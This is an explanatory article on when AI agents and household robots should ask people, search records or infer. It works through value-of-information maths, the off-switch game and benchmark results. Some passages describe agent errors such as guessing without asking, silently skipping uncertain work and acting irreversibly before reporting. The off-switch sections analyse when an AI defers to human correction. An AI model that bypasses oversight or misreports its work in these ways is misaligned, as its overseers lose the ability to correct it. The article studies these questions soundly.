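# When AI Agents and Robots Should Ask People Rather Than Infer or Look Things Up

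## Asking, looking up and inferring

An agent is a robot or software system that carries out a task over several steps with some freedom in how it does so. At some point it will lack something it needs, and it must either manage alone or ask a person for help. For example, a household robot's owner tells it to clear the old food out of the fridge, then goes upstairs. The robot finds an unlabeled plastic container with something brown inside. A man is reading at the kitchen table.

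The robot can infer, which means acting on what it already believes. If it believes that most unlabelled brown food is leftovers, it throws the food away. It can look things up by any means that needs no person's help, such as searching stored camera images for the day the container appeared. Or it can ask the man. The guess may be wrong, and the food can't be eaten once it has been in the bin. The search takes time and may turn up nothing. The question interrupts the man, which makes him lose his place and perhaps annoys him, and he may not know the answer.

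### How an agent comes to ask

Inference starts from belief, and engineers usually write a belief as a probability. If a robot gives a probability of 0.9 that a carton of milk has gone sour, the number measures how strongly the evidence so far points that way, not how often past cartons were sour. The robot should raise the number if the carton is swollen and lower it if the printed date is still two weeks away. Such probabilities are useful only if they match outcomes over many cases, so that about nine in ten of the cartons rated 0.9 really are sour. An overconfident agent will guess when it should ask.

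Many current agents make their choices with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. To turn the model into an agent, engineers wrap it in a second program that runs a loop. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop for robots. The outer program gathers the instruction, stored notes and fresh sensor readings. The model reads them and names a tool to use, such as driving somewhere or picking something up. The outer program runs the tool, adds the result to what the model reads next, and repeats until the model names no tool. In the paper's system, Thea, asking the user is one of these tools. Asking halts the task until the user answers, and a memory file keeps settled answers so that the robot doesn't ask the same question twice.

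Thea's designers want the robot to ask only after it has consulted its map of the scene and its current camera views. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, reverse the order for software agents. Their system samples several readings of what the user might want and checks whether they lead to different actions. If they do, it asks the user. If the goal is clear but the right action still isn't, it looks things up, and otherwise it acts. They start with the user because what needs looking up can depend on the goal. For example, a robot told to throw out "old" food has to check the date if "old" means past its date, but smell the food if it means spoiled. That seems right, but in their test a language model plays the user, so questions don't interrupt a real person.

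### Two ways to get it wrong

A missed question is a case where the agent guessed when it should have asked. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a company's stock to be added to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent guesses Apple, uses a tool only to look up the ticker symbol for that guess, and adds the stock. When the user later names Zeta Corp, the agent adds that too but leaves Apple on the list.

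A second model in the same comparison asks for the company's name. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded responses more likely. What a model learns about asking therefore depends on what the reward measures. If the reward doesn't penalize questions, training does little to limit them.

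Agents also need to hold back, because they can make the opposite error of asking for what they could have found, inferred or done without. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) shows both errors in the same set of models. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing systems, in which agents operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated and only 24% were about one the user had left out. Yet on the information-finding tasks, which had most of the omitted requirements, only two models (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Telling such models to ask more or less often would trade one error for the other, so they need to get better at choosing when to ask.

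A needless question can also make a task fail, which is worse than annoying the user. In one case from *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asked which year the user meant, when the website was the better source. The website held data for 2024, but all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, and all four attempts failed.

An unsure agent has options besides stopping completely and guessing silently. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes an agent that asks and waits from one that keeps working while it asks, and from one that keeps working but flags its assumptions. The robot could clear the other shelves and ask about the container when the owner comes down. Throwing the container away and reporting the assumption afterwards would be a poor choice, because flagging an assumption helps only while someone can still undo the action. The classification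 also includes silently skipping the uncertain part, which would let the owner believe the fridge was finished.

### What can be missing

**A fact held in records** calls for a look-up. Li and colleagues studied 19,022 decision steps from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. A language model labelled the steps, and the researchers corrected the labels. In 89.1% of the steps, the agent could find the answer using tools, policy documents, calculation or the conversation so far. In the other 10.9%, only the customer could provide it. The researchers also counted 645 needless questions, typically for an identifier or order detail that a tool would have returned. The 89.1% figure should not be assumed to hold for a kitchen robot, which is unlikely to have a database like an airline's. The figure also includes steps where the agent should have rechecked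 a calculation rather than looked up a fact.

**A fact that only someone on the spot can observe** can't be looked up, because the physical world, as Wang and colleagues put it, "keeps no record to consult". The robot should try its own sensors first. If they can't detect what it needs to know, such as whether the food smells off or who put it there an hour ago, it needs to ask a person. Almost anyone present will do, because reporting a smell requires no authority.

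**A preference** usually calls for a clarifying question, one about what the principal wants or meant. The principal is the person on whose behalf the agent acts, here the owner upstairs. Her preference about week-old curry may not be recorded anywhere, because nobody had a reason to write it down, and she may not have formed one until the question came up. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version. One tells the robot to pour coffee into a mug when the room holds a ceramic mug and a glass one. The paper classes 42% of the instructions as matters of preference, on which a good robot should always ask. Another 42.5% depend on common sense, such as whether to wash the salad, and the robot should seldom ask about these. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, where the paper treats an obvious question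 as easier to excuse.

Outside the benchmark, a robot doesn't always have to ask about preferences. Ivanova and colleagues deliberately exclude any earlier interaction between person and robot, so every preference is unknown, but a robot that has made the same person's coffee for a year has evidence of how that person likes it. *PARAssist* (2026) reviews service robots that fill in preferences from remembered conversations, or infer what a user intends from the objects the user has just handled. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of this approach. A robot can recognise every cup on a table and still be unable to tell reliably from appearance whose is whose or where each belongs, and it may generalise wrongly even from examples the user has given. An agent can therefore look up a preference somebody has already expressed, and can sometimes apply it to a similar case,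 but it mostly has to ask about new ones.

Hu and colleagues' system asks about an object while the user is handling it, and only about gaps that could affect the robot's later help. That filter is sensible for any question, because a robot that would leave the container alone whatever the answer has no reason to ask. Of 18 people who tried the system in a simulated home, 11 preferred it to being questioned afterwards or having to start the teaching themselves, although some said the questions interrupted them.

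**A permission** doesn't exist until the person with the right to give it does so, whereas a preference is already a fact about a person, even if it's hard to discover. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) uses the example of a borrowed car, where the owner's consent removes the other person's obligation not to take it. If the brown food belongs to a flatmate who hasn't agreed to anything, the robot can't find permission by searching the files in the house, because none has been given.

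Philosophers disagree about whether consent has to be communicated. Some think a private decision to waive the right is enough, while others think the person must also communicate it, or at least try to. Renzo takes a middle position, arguing that a private waiver the other party isn't sensitive to is defective consent, and that the other party still owes the person something, perhaps an apology or an explanation. The dispute changes little for the robot, because it can't detect a private waiver. It isn't enough on any of these views that the flatmate *would have* agreed.

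A robot can look up or infer some permissions. The flatmate may have left a standing one, such as "bin anything of mine older than a week". *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a person acting for someone else has implied legal authority to do whatever they "reasonably understand" the task to require. Clearing a fridge requires opening it and moving containers, so the robot doesn't need to ask about either. Implied authority doesn't cover destroying a flatmate's dinner, and the robot's owner could not authorise that on the flatmate's behalf anyway. The law can make a human agent pay for exceeding their authority, so one who spends $150 when authorised to spend $100 may have to cover the extra $50. A robot has no money to lose, so its limits have to come from its design and from whoever is responsible for it.

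A robot needs **physical help**, not information, if the container has frozen to the shelf. Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *I Can't Help Myself!*, distinguish requests for physical action from requests for information. When a robot needs physical action, its alternatives to asking are to try again or give up.

### Who can be asked

The right person to ask depends on what is missing, and the nearest person is often the wrong one.

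| Person | What they know | What they may decide | What they owe the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Their own wishes, habits and belongings | What the task is, and what happens to their own things | No duty, but they gain from answering |
| Another user present | The household, and their own belongings | Their own things, and shared matters as far as the household has agreed | Little, though they share the benefit |
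| Bystander | What anyone on the spot can observe | Nothing about the task | Nothing |
| Remote assistant | How the agent works, and what its sensors transmit | What the employer and the owner have authorised | An answer, as part of the job |

An agent can have more than one principal. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three types: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. It distinguishes them from people whose interests count but who give no instructions, such as the other party when Claude translates for a user. It also states that Claude should respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". By that standard, a flatmate who shares the robot may decide to throw out his own soup but not the owner's.

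*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) defines a bystander as someone who shares neither the robot's task nor its goal but occupies some of the same space. In the study for *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), participants acted out street encounters, some wearing a box to play a delivery robot in difficulty and others playing pedestrians. Ten participants gave their lack of responsibility for the robot as a reason not to help, and one objected to serving as "free labour" for a company. Participants gave these reasons after role-play, so the reasons are better evidence of what people think they owe a robot than of what they would do for one.

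A remote assistant is a person employed to answer an agent's questions from a distance, who may also take over its controls. Owners of 1X's home robot NEO can schedule an operator to guide it through a chore it hasn't learned, according to The Robot Report. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that operators step in only on request, and that the robot's ears light up blue when one has permission to take over. An operator could work the frozen container loose, but would know no better than the robot whether the owner wants the contents.

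Now suppose the man at the table is a guest. He is the easiest person to ask, and when the robot holds up the container he says, "Sure, chuck it." *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants built for one user that end up dealing with several people, recommends checking which principal the assistant represents, whether an approval is valid for that principal, and whether the action stays within what the principal authorised. The guest's approval isn't valid for the owner. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) urges the same caution about directions from people a household device has not been assigned to follow, and about intentions the device infers from somebody's gaze or behaviour. Otherwise, it argues, requests passed between devices could gradually turn them to purposes nobody authorised.

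The guest may still know something useful, such as "She cooked that last night", which probably settles the matter, but if he says "Chuck it", that is only advice. Anthropic similarly treats instructions inside an email that a user shares as information, not as commands. So it is better for the robot to ask the guest when the food was made than to ask him for permission to throw it away. If he doesn't know, the robot should leave the container where it is until the owner comes down. If the food is his own, the robot needs only his permission.

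### Why the evidence can disagree

Decision theory can work out when a question is worth asking, but only by assuming how bad each outcome would be. Laboratory volunteers have already agreed to take part. Liang and colleagues point out that much research on robots asking for help assumes a willing helper, which they did not reliably find among strangers in university buildings. Many benchmarks and training experiments use a simulated user that never tires of questions. Records from deployed systems involve people doing real work, but they show the questions agents asked more clearly than the ones agents should have asked, which may leave no trace.

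## Theory: when an answer is worth an interruption

The value of information is how much better an agent's decision is expected to be once it has an answer. To calculate it, take the expected result of the agent's best act with the answer, and subtract the expected result of its best act without it. An expected result is an average over everything that might be true, with each possibility weighted by its probability. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a formula for the value of a question q that amounts to this:

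VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is what the agent believes now, b_y is what it would believe after hearing the answer y, and V is the expected result of the best action under a given belief. The sum runs over every answer the person might give, because the agent must calculate it before hearing the answer.

A question also takes the person's time, breaks their concentration or annoys them. The interruption cost, c, measures this burden. An agent that asks can expect the sum minus c, while an agent that acts at once can expect V(b). So an agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c.

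The formula gives a value of zero to any answer that couldn't change what the agent does. If the robot at the fridge can see that the brown food has gone mouldy, it has no reason to ask whether it's curry or stew, however unsure it is, because it would throw out either one.

A free answer can't have negative value to an agent that may ignore it. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) sketches the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof of this. Good assumed that the agent picks the act with the best expected result, that learning doesn't change the agent's options or their values, and that the agent is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability.

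### The fridge in numbers

Suppose the food isn't visibly mouldy, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.85 to the owner no longer wanting it. The loss is 20 for throwing away food she wants, 2 for keeping food she doesn't want, and 0 for the right choice. Throwing the food away has an expected loss of 0.15 × 20 = 3, and keeping it has an expected loss of 0.85 × 2 = 1.7. Without an answer, the robot should keep the food, even though it's fairly sure she doesn't want it. If she always answers correctly, asking reduces the expected loss from 1.7 to 0, so the answer is worth 1.7.

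Now suppose the person asked is right only 90% of the time, whether or not the food is wanted. If the robot follows the answer, it throws away wanted food with probability 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015, for an expected loss of 0.30. It keeps unwanted food with probability 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085, for an expected loss of 0.17. The total is 0.47, so the answer is worth 1.7 − 0.47 = 1.23. Someone who is right less than about 64% of the time isn't worth asking, because the robot should keep the food whatever they say.

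The value of a perfect answer changes with the robot's belief:

| Probability that the food is unwanted | Expected cost of keeping it | Expected cost of throwing it away | Best act without an answer | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.00 | Keep | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.70 | 3.00 | Keep | 1.70 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.00 | Throw away | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.20 | Throw away | 0.20 |

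The robot is most unsure at a probability of 0.50, but it gains less from asking there than at 0.85. Keeping the food by mistake does little harm, so a robot with no idea can leave the container alone. The answer is worth most at about 0.91, where keeping the food and throwing it away have equal expected losses.

The robot could also inspect the container. Suppose inspecting adds a loss of 0.2, settles the matter half the time, and otherwise leaves the belief at 0.85. If the owner's answers are perfect, asking at once adds a loss of c. Inspecting first adds an expected loss of 0.2 plus half of c, because the robot then needs to ask only half the time, so it is better when c is more than 0.4. If c is above 1.7, the robot should inspect and, if that doesn't settle the matter, keep the food without asking.

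When the person is right 90% of the time, looking first is better even if asking has no cost. Asking immediately has an expected cost of 0.47. Looking first lowers this to 0.2 + 0.235 = 0.435, because half the time the robot no longer has to rely on an answer that might be wrong.

### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

An agent doesn't have to repeat this calculation every time. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, turned it into probability cut-offs. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this help with the message on screen, using a text classifier trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't.

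Horvitz assigned values to acting and to doing nothing, both when the user wants help and when the user doesn't. The expected value of acting minus that of doing nothing rises linearly with the probability that the user wants help. Acting becomes the better choice above the probability at which the two expected values are equal. This threshold is the loss from wrongly acting divided by the sum of the losses from wrongly acting and wrongly doing nothing. For the fridge, it is 20 / (20 + 2), or about 0.91.

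Asking adds a third line to the graph. It's usually better than an unwanted action but worse than doing the right thing unprompted, so it tends to be the best choice at intermediate probabilities. The single cut-off then becomes two, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. If a question about the food has a penalty of 1 and the answer is perfect, the robot should keep the food at probabilities below 0.5, ask between 0.5 and 0.95, and throw it away above 0.95. If the penalty is 2, the robot shouldn't ask at any probability.

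The cut-offs depend on the situation. A user who is deep in other work loses more from an unwanted action, which raises the probability needed to act. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers it. Horvitz also studied when to make the offer. People spent longer on long messages before they were ready for the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. If the user ignored its question, it disappeared. The paper presents a design, with timing data from several users, but doesn't test whether people did better with these cut-offs than with a simpler rule.

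### Letting the person decide

So far the robot has heard a person's answer and then made the decision itself, but in the off-switch game the person decides. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) devised the game in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that it fits any case in which an agent can hand a decision to a person.

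A robot is considering an action without knowing its value to the person, U. It can act and get U, do nothing and get 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person. A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. On average, that is at least as good as always acting or always doing nothing, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds however confident the robot is, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

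Neth works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob can book Alice an expensive hotel or propose it to her first. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes it, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so proposing is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. Booking without asking is then worth 40 on average, and proposing is worth 40.5.

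A small chance of error by Alice is enough to erase the 0.5 advantage of proposing. If she gives the wrong reply with probability ε, regardless of what the hotel is worth to her, proposing is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. Almost all of the loss comes from Alice turning down a hotel she would have liked. The general formula from Wängberg and colleagues accounts for such errors by including separate probabilities that the person blocks a good action or allows a bad one.

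Good's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that an agent can ignore what it learns, and Rob has to do what Alice says. If Rob could listen and then choose, asking Alice would never make the expected result worse, leaving aside the burden of interrupting her, though at an error rate of 2% Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent that needs permission should follow the reply, but an agent that only needs a fact can weigh the reply against its other evidence.

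How much harm people's errors do depends on which decisions they get wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model someone who mostly gets important decisions right and makes mistakes on ones that hardly matter. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) similarly models a person who struggles to tell apart two options of nearly equal value. Such errors do little harm, so a robot can tolerate an error rate above Neth's 1.2%.

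For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and a correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A robot should wait if it is unsure and the person is discerning, but not if it is confident and the person's choices have little to do with the action's value. The paper's example of the second case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

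Even a perfectly rational person can give a bad reply if the robot knows something that they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. Running the code is worth 3 if both are old and 5 if both are new. Running old code on the new system is worth −1, and running new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth −5. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user should agree only when the computer runs the new system, and the average result is worth 1. The assistant does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

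Asking does poorly in this example because the question leaves out what the assistant knows. If the assistant told the user which system the code was for, the user could approve exactly the matching cases, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. So a robot asking about the container should mention, for example, that the container has been in the fridge for nine days.

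All of these results assume that being interrupted with a question doesn't leave the person worse off. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original result needs this assumption, and the hotel example shows why. When Rob is 90% sure, a question isn't worth asking if the interruption leaves Alice worse off by more than 0.5, even if she never makes a mistake.

### Estimating the value with a language model

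The fridge example came with probabilities and costs, but an agent that receives a request in ordinary language has to estimate its own. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that uses a language model for each part of the calculation.

In the question-answering version of REVOIR, the model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The system rescales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities. The model then drafts five possible questions. For each question, it simulates how a user with each of the five meanings would reply, updates the scores, drafts a new response and rates it. The value of asking a question is the average rating minus a penalty for the messages. REVOIR asks its best question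 if that value is higher than the value of responding straight away. If the user can correct a wrong response afterwards, the value of responding also includes what the system could learn from the correction.

The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film that has been remade several times. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 when it answered directly and 0.619 when it was given the correct answer to put into words, which left little room for improvement. REVOIR scored 0.537 with an average of 1.9 questions per conversation and 0.553 with 5.6. A variant that valued questions by how much they reduced uncertainty, whether or not the answer improved, peaked at 0.540 with 5.3 questions.

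On correctness alone, REVOIR scored lower than one version of ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. That version sampled ReAct 20 times and let the samples vote on whether to ask. It scored 0.564 with 5.6 questions, but processed more than three times as much text as REVOIR's most compute-intensive setting. REVOIR's advantage is clearer when questions are penalized, and clearer still when users can also make corrections. At its largest word budget, letting users correct wrong answers cut REVOIR's questions from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, with another 1.3 corrections. The uncertainty-reducing variant went from 9.1 questions to 10.2 questions and corrections combined. Asking fewer questions is sensible when mistakes are easy to correct, but not when a robot is about to do something it can't undo, such as throwing away someone's dinner.

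When allowed to reason, one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to answer for several versions of the film at once, and its direct answers beat every method that asked questions, though the marking didn't penalise length. Covering all the likely meanings is often a good alternative to asking when the output is text, but it doesn't work for a robot that must either keep the food or throw it away.

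The other test, ADAPT, has an agent carry out cooking tasks in a simulated home for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR, using Llama-3.1-70B and examples of other users' preferences, satisfied 58.8% of preferences for types of user in its examples and 56.0% for new types. A model trained specifically to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5%, about the same as an agent that always asked, with an eleventh as many questions. The examples therefore account for only part of REVOIR's lead over the trained model. The researchers set the penalty for a question at just 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so ADAPT mostly tests whether REVOIR can tell a useful question from a useless one and provides little evidence about how well it would spare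 a busy person.

No real user took part in either test. Nine people later read logged conversations from the question-answering task and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. A simulated user that rejects acceptable answers makes clarification look more necessary than it is. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess."

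### Objections to the calculation

**Nobody knows exactly how much an interruption burdens a person.** Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and call this a simplification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize a message only when it exceeds a word limit, regardless of what the person was doing when it arrived. Experiments can measure some of the burden, but an agent in someone's kitchen will still have to estimate it. Horvitz's practical alternative is to let designers or users set the cut-offs for when to ask. Those cut-offs still imply a penalty for interrupting, as does every other rule for asking, including "always ask" and "never ask", so leaving the penalty out of the calculation doesn't avoid the problem.

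The estimates often don't need to be precise either. If the loss from throwing away wanted food is 10 instead of 20, the expected loss from binning the food falls from 3 to 1.5, and the robot's best choice without asking switches from keeping it to binning it. But the value of a perfect answer only falls from 1.7 to 1.5, so if interrupting the person counts as a loss of 0.5, the robot should ask in both cases.

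**The agent's beliefs may be wrong**, and this is the more serious objection. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.99 that the food is unwanted when the evidence supports only 0.85. It values a perfect answer at 0.2, so it won't ask if it counts the interruption as a loss of 0.5, and it throws the food away when the true expected loss is 3. The calculation can't reveal the mistake because the mistaken belief is one of its inputs. Neth raises the same worry about the hotel. Rob's decision to book without asking is only as good as its confidence that Alice will like the place, and the point of having Rob defer was that designers wouldn't need to get such beliefs exactly right.

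Language models can also ask too many questions. Dong and colleagues tested their version of the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, against methods that included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a set level. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis, when the penalty for each question was raised to 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. An agent that valued its questions correctly shouldn't expect to do worse than one that never asks, so the model was probably overestimating what it would learn. Its probabilities were also less reliable for diagnosis than for animals.

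They reply that the rule did well in most conditions despite these errors, and that better-calibrated models will improve it. Unlike a rule based on a fixed confidence level, it also takes the stakes into account. When a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal, the agent kept asking about symptoms for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped. That is a good reason to prefer it to a confidence rule, but not to trust it with an irreversible action when nobody has checked the model's probabilities against outcomes.

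**A robot that looks only one question ahead can miss a useful sequence of questions.** Suppose the food belongs to the owner and a flatmate jointly, and the robot gives a probability of 0.8 that each of them, independently, doesn't want it. Throwing it away means a loss of 20 if either wants it, and keeping it means a loss of 2 if neither does. The robot should keep it, with an expected loss of 0.64 × 2 = 1.28. If the owner says she doesn't want it, the probability that neither does rises to 0.8, still below the 0.91 needed to justify throwing it away. Asking only one person therefore can't change the decision, so a robot that looks one question ahead will never ask. But if each question adds a loss of 0.3, asking the owner and then, if she doesn't want it, the flatmate would add only 0.54 on average and establish whether either of them wants the food.

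The same short-sightedness can make an agent ask too soon. In the earlier example with the look, suppose a question carries a penalty of 1. If the robot judges each step on its own, asking gains 1.7 − 1 = 0.7 and looking gains 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65, so it asks and incurs the penalty of 1. Looking first and asking only if necessary would have incurred a total penalty of 0.7 on average.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that REVOIR is short-sighted in this way, but say that planning a whole conversation exactly is computationally infeasible. REVOIR repeats its calculation after each answer, which helps once a conversation has started, but the agent still won't ask a first question that looks worthless on its own. A designer can fix simple cases by having the agent evaluate short plans, such as "look, then ask" or "ask both flatmates", as if each were a single option. This gets harder when the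 agent can search many times, or when several agents are waiting for the same person.

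## Theory: search, keep working or ask a busy person

The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) covers both repeated searches and several agents waiting for one person. Suppose the fridge's owner wants everything more than five days old thrown out, so the robot needs to know when the brown food went in. It can search its stored camera images or message the owner, who is upstairs and checks her phone now and then. It also has other shelves to clear, which it can do without knowing the date.

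The model divides time into periods. In each period, the robot can run one search, do one unit of other work, or wait. It can also send a question, which stays pending until the owner answers. The robot can keep working or searching in the meantime, and if a search succeeds before she answers, it withdraws the question. The task is complete once the robot has the date and has finished the other work.

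| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the records contain the missing fact | 0.6 |
| α | Probability that one search finds the fact, if it is there | 0.5 |
| a | Probability that the person is available in any one period | 0.5 |
| k | Number of searches that have failed so far | Starts at 0 |
| w | Cost of each period in which the task is unfinished | 1 |
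| c | Cost of each search | 0.1 |
| κ | Cost of notifying the person of a question | Varies |
| η | Cost of the person's time in answering | 1 |

The model splits the interruption cost into κ and η because, when the robot withdraws a question in time, the owner's phone has still buzzed but she spends no time answering.

Every failed search is some evidence that the images don't show the food going in. After k failures, the probability that the next search succeeds is

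q(k) = pα(1−α)^k / (1 − p + p(1−α)^k)

The denominator is the probability that k searches in a row fail, either because the fact isn't in the records (1 − p) or because it is there but every search missed it. In the example, q falls from 0.30 at the start to 0.21 after one failure and 0.04 after four. If no record could settle the matter, as with a permission that nobody has given, p is 0 and searching is pointless.

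### How many failed searches to tolerate

A robot with no other work left can only search or wait for the owner. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that its best policy depends only on the number of failed searches and whether it has already asked. One cut-off determines when it should ask, and another determines when it should give up searching if the owner hasn't answered yet.

Suppose the robot has asked and the owner is away. Another search is worthwhile if

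q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the owner η, the time it takes to answer, and saves the robot the rest of the wait, which lasts 1/a periods on average, with a loss of w in each. In the example the two savings add up to 3, so the robot should keep searching until five searches have failed. The condition doesn't include the notification because it has already gone out.

Before the robot asks, a successful search saves the notification as well. Searching for one period before asking raises the other expected costs by about 0.48, because the owner might have answered in that period, and it saves κ with probability 0.3. So the robot should ask at once if κ is less than 0.48 / 0.3, or about 1.6. The same comparison after each further failure gives the last column of this table:

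| Failed searches | Chance that the next one succeeds | Value of searching while a question waits | Ask now if a notification costs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.64 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.41 | 5.96 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.24 | 11.72 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.13 | 23.00 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.07 | 46.13 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 93.07 |

If the penalty for a notification is 1.5, the robot asks immediately and searches while it waits. If the penalty is 8, it asks after three failed searches. If the penalty is 60, perhaps because the message would wake the owner, it asks after six. Here it runs one more search than it would if it had already asked, because a successful search would make the message unnecessary.

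Language models don't reliably stop this way on their own. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents that had a search tool that kept failing and a slower, costlier backup. Two of the models sensibly switched at the first useless result, but no agent became noticeably more likely to switch as useless results accumulated. The measured increase was at most 0.02. When the researchers disabled the tool after five results that the agent itself had judged useless, the increase was 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.30 for Qwen3-8B. Showing agents a running count of their useless results helped only one model appreciably, and that model stopped early regardless of what it had found. These are small models and stronger ones may do better, but the program that runs the agent can easily count failures, so there is little reason to leave the counting to the model.

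### Why a good agent may ask more

Wang, Liu and Wang show that a robot with other shelves to clear can be right to ask sooner than one with no other work, though one might expect the opposite. In their example, a single search settles whether the records contain the fact (α = 1), the chance that they do is 0.5, and the owner is available half the time. A search costs 0.1, and the other three costs are each 1.

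With no other work, the expected total cost is 3.10 if the robot searches first and 3.30 if it asks first, so it should search. If it also has one shelf to clear, asking first is better. When the robot searches first, it succeeds half the time and then needs another period to clear the shelf, so the expected cost rises by 0.50 to 3.60. When it asks first, it can clear the shelf while the owner answers. The shelf then adds a period only if the owner is away and the search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected cost rises by 0.25 to 3.55. Switching from searching first to asking first raises the probability that the owner has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75 and halves the expected number of searches.

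In this example the switch happens only if p is between 0.42 and 0.525. The tendency holds much more widely when a robot can search repeatedly. Across a grid of values for p and a, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of cases.

Being able to withdraw a question has a similar effect. If the robot with one shelf had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would cost 4.00 and searching first would cost 3.60, so it would search first and send a question half the time. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question, it asks every time, and the probability that the owner answers rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The extra notifications add 0.50 to the cost and the extra answers add 0.25, but finishing the task sooner saves 0.75 and searching less saves 0.05.

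That is a net gain of only 0.05, and it comes from accepting more interruptions in return for less delay. If the penalty for a notification were 1.1 instead of 1, the gain would disappear. With repeated searches, the option to withdraw lowered the overall penalty in every setting tested, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average, and in 19% to 40% of settings it also raised the number of answers. So an agent that asks few questions isn't necessarily a good one, but designers who use this result to justify more questions need a decent estimate of how much a notification burdens the person.

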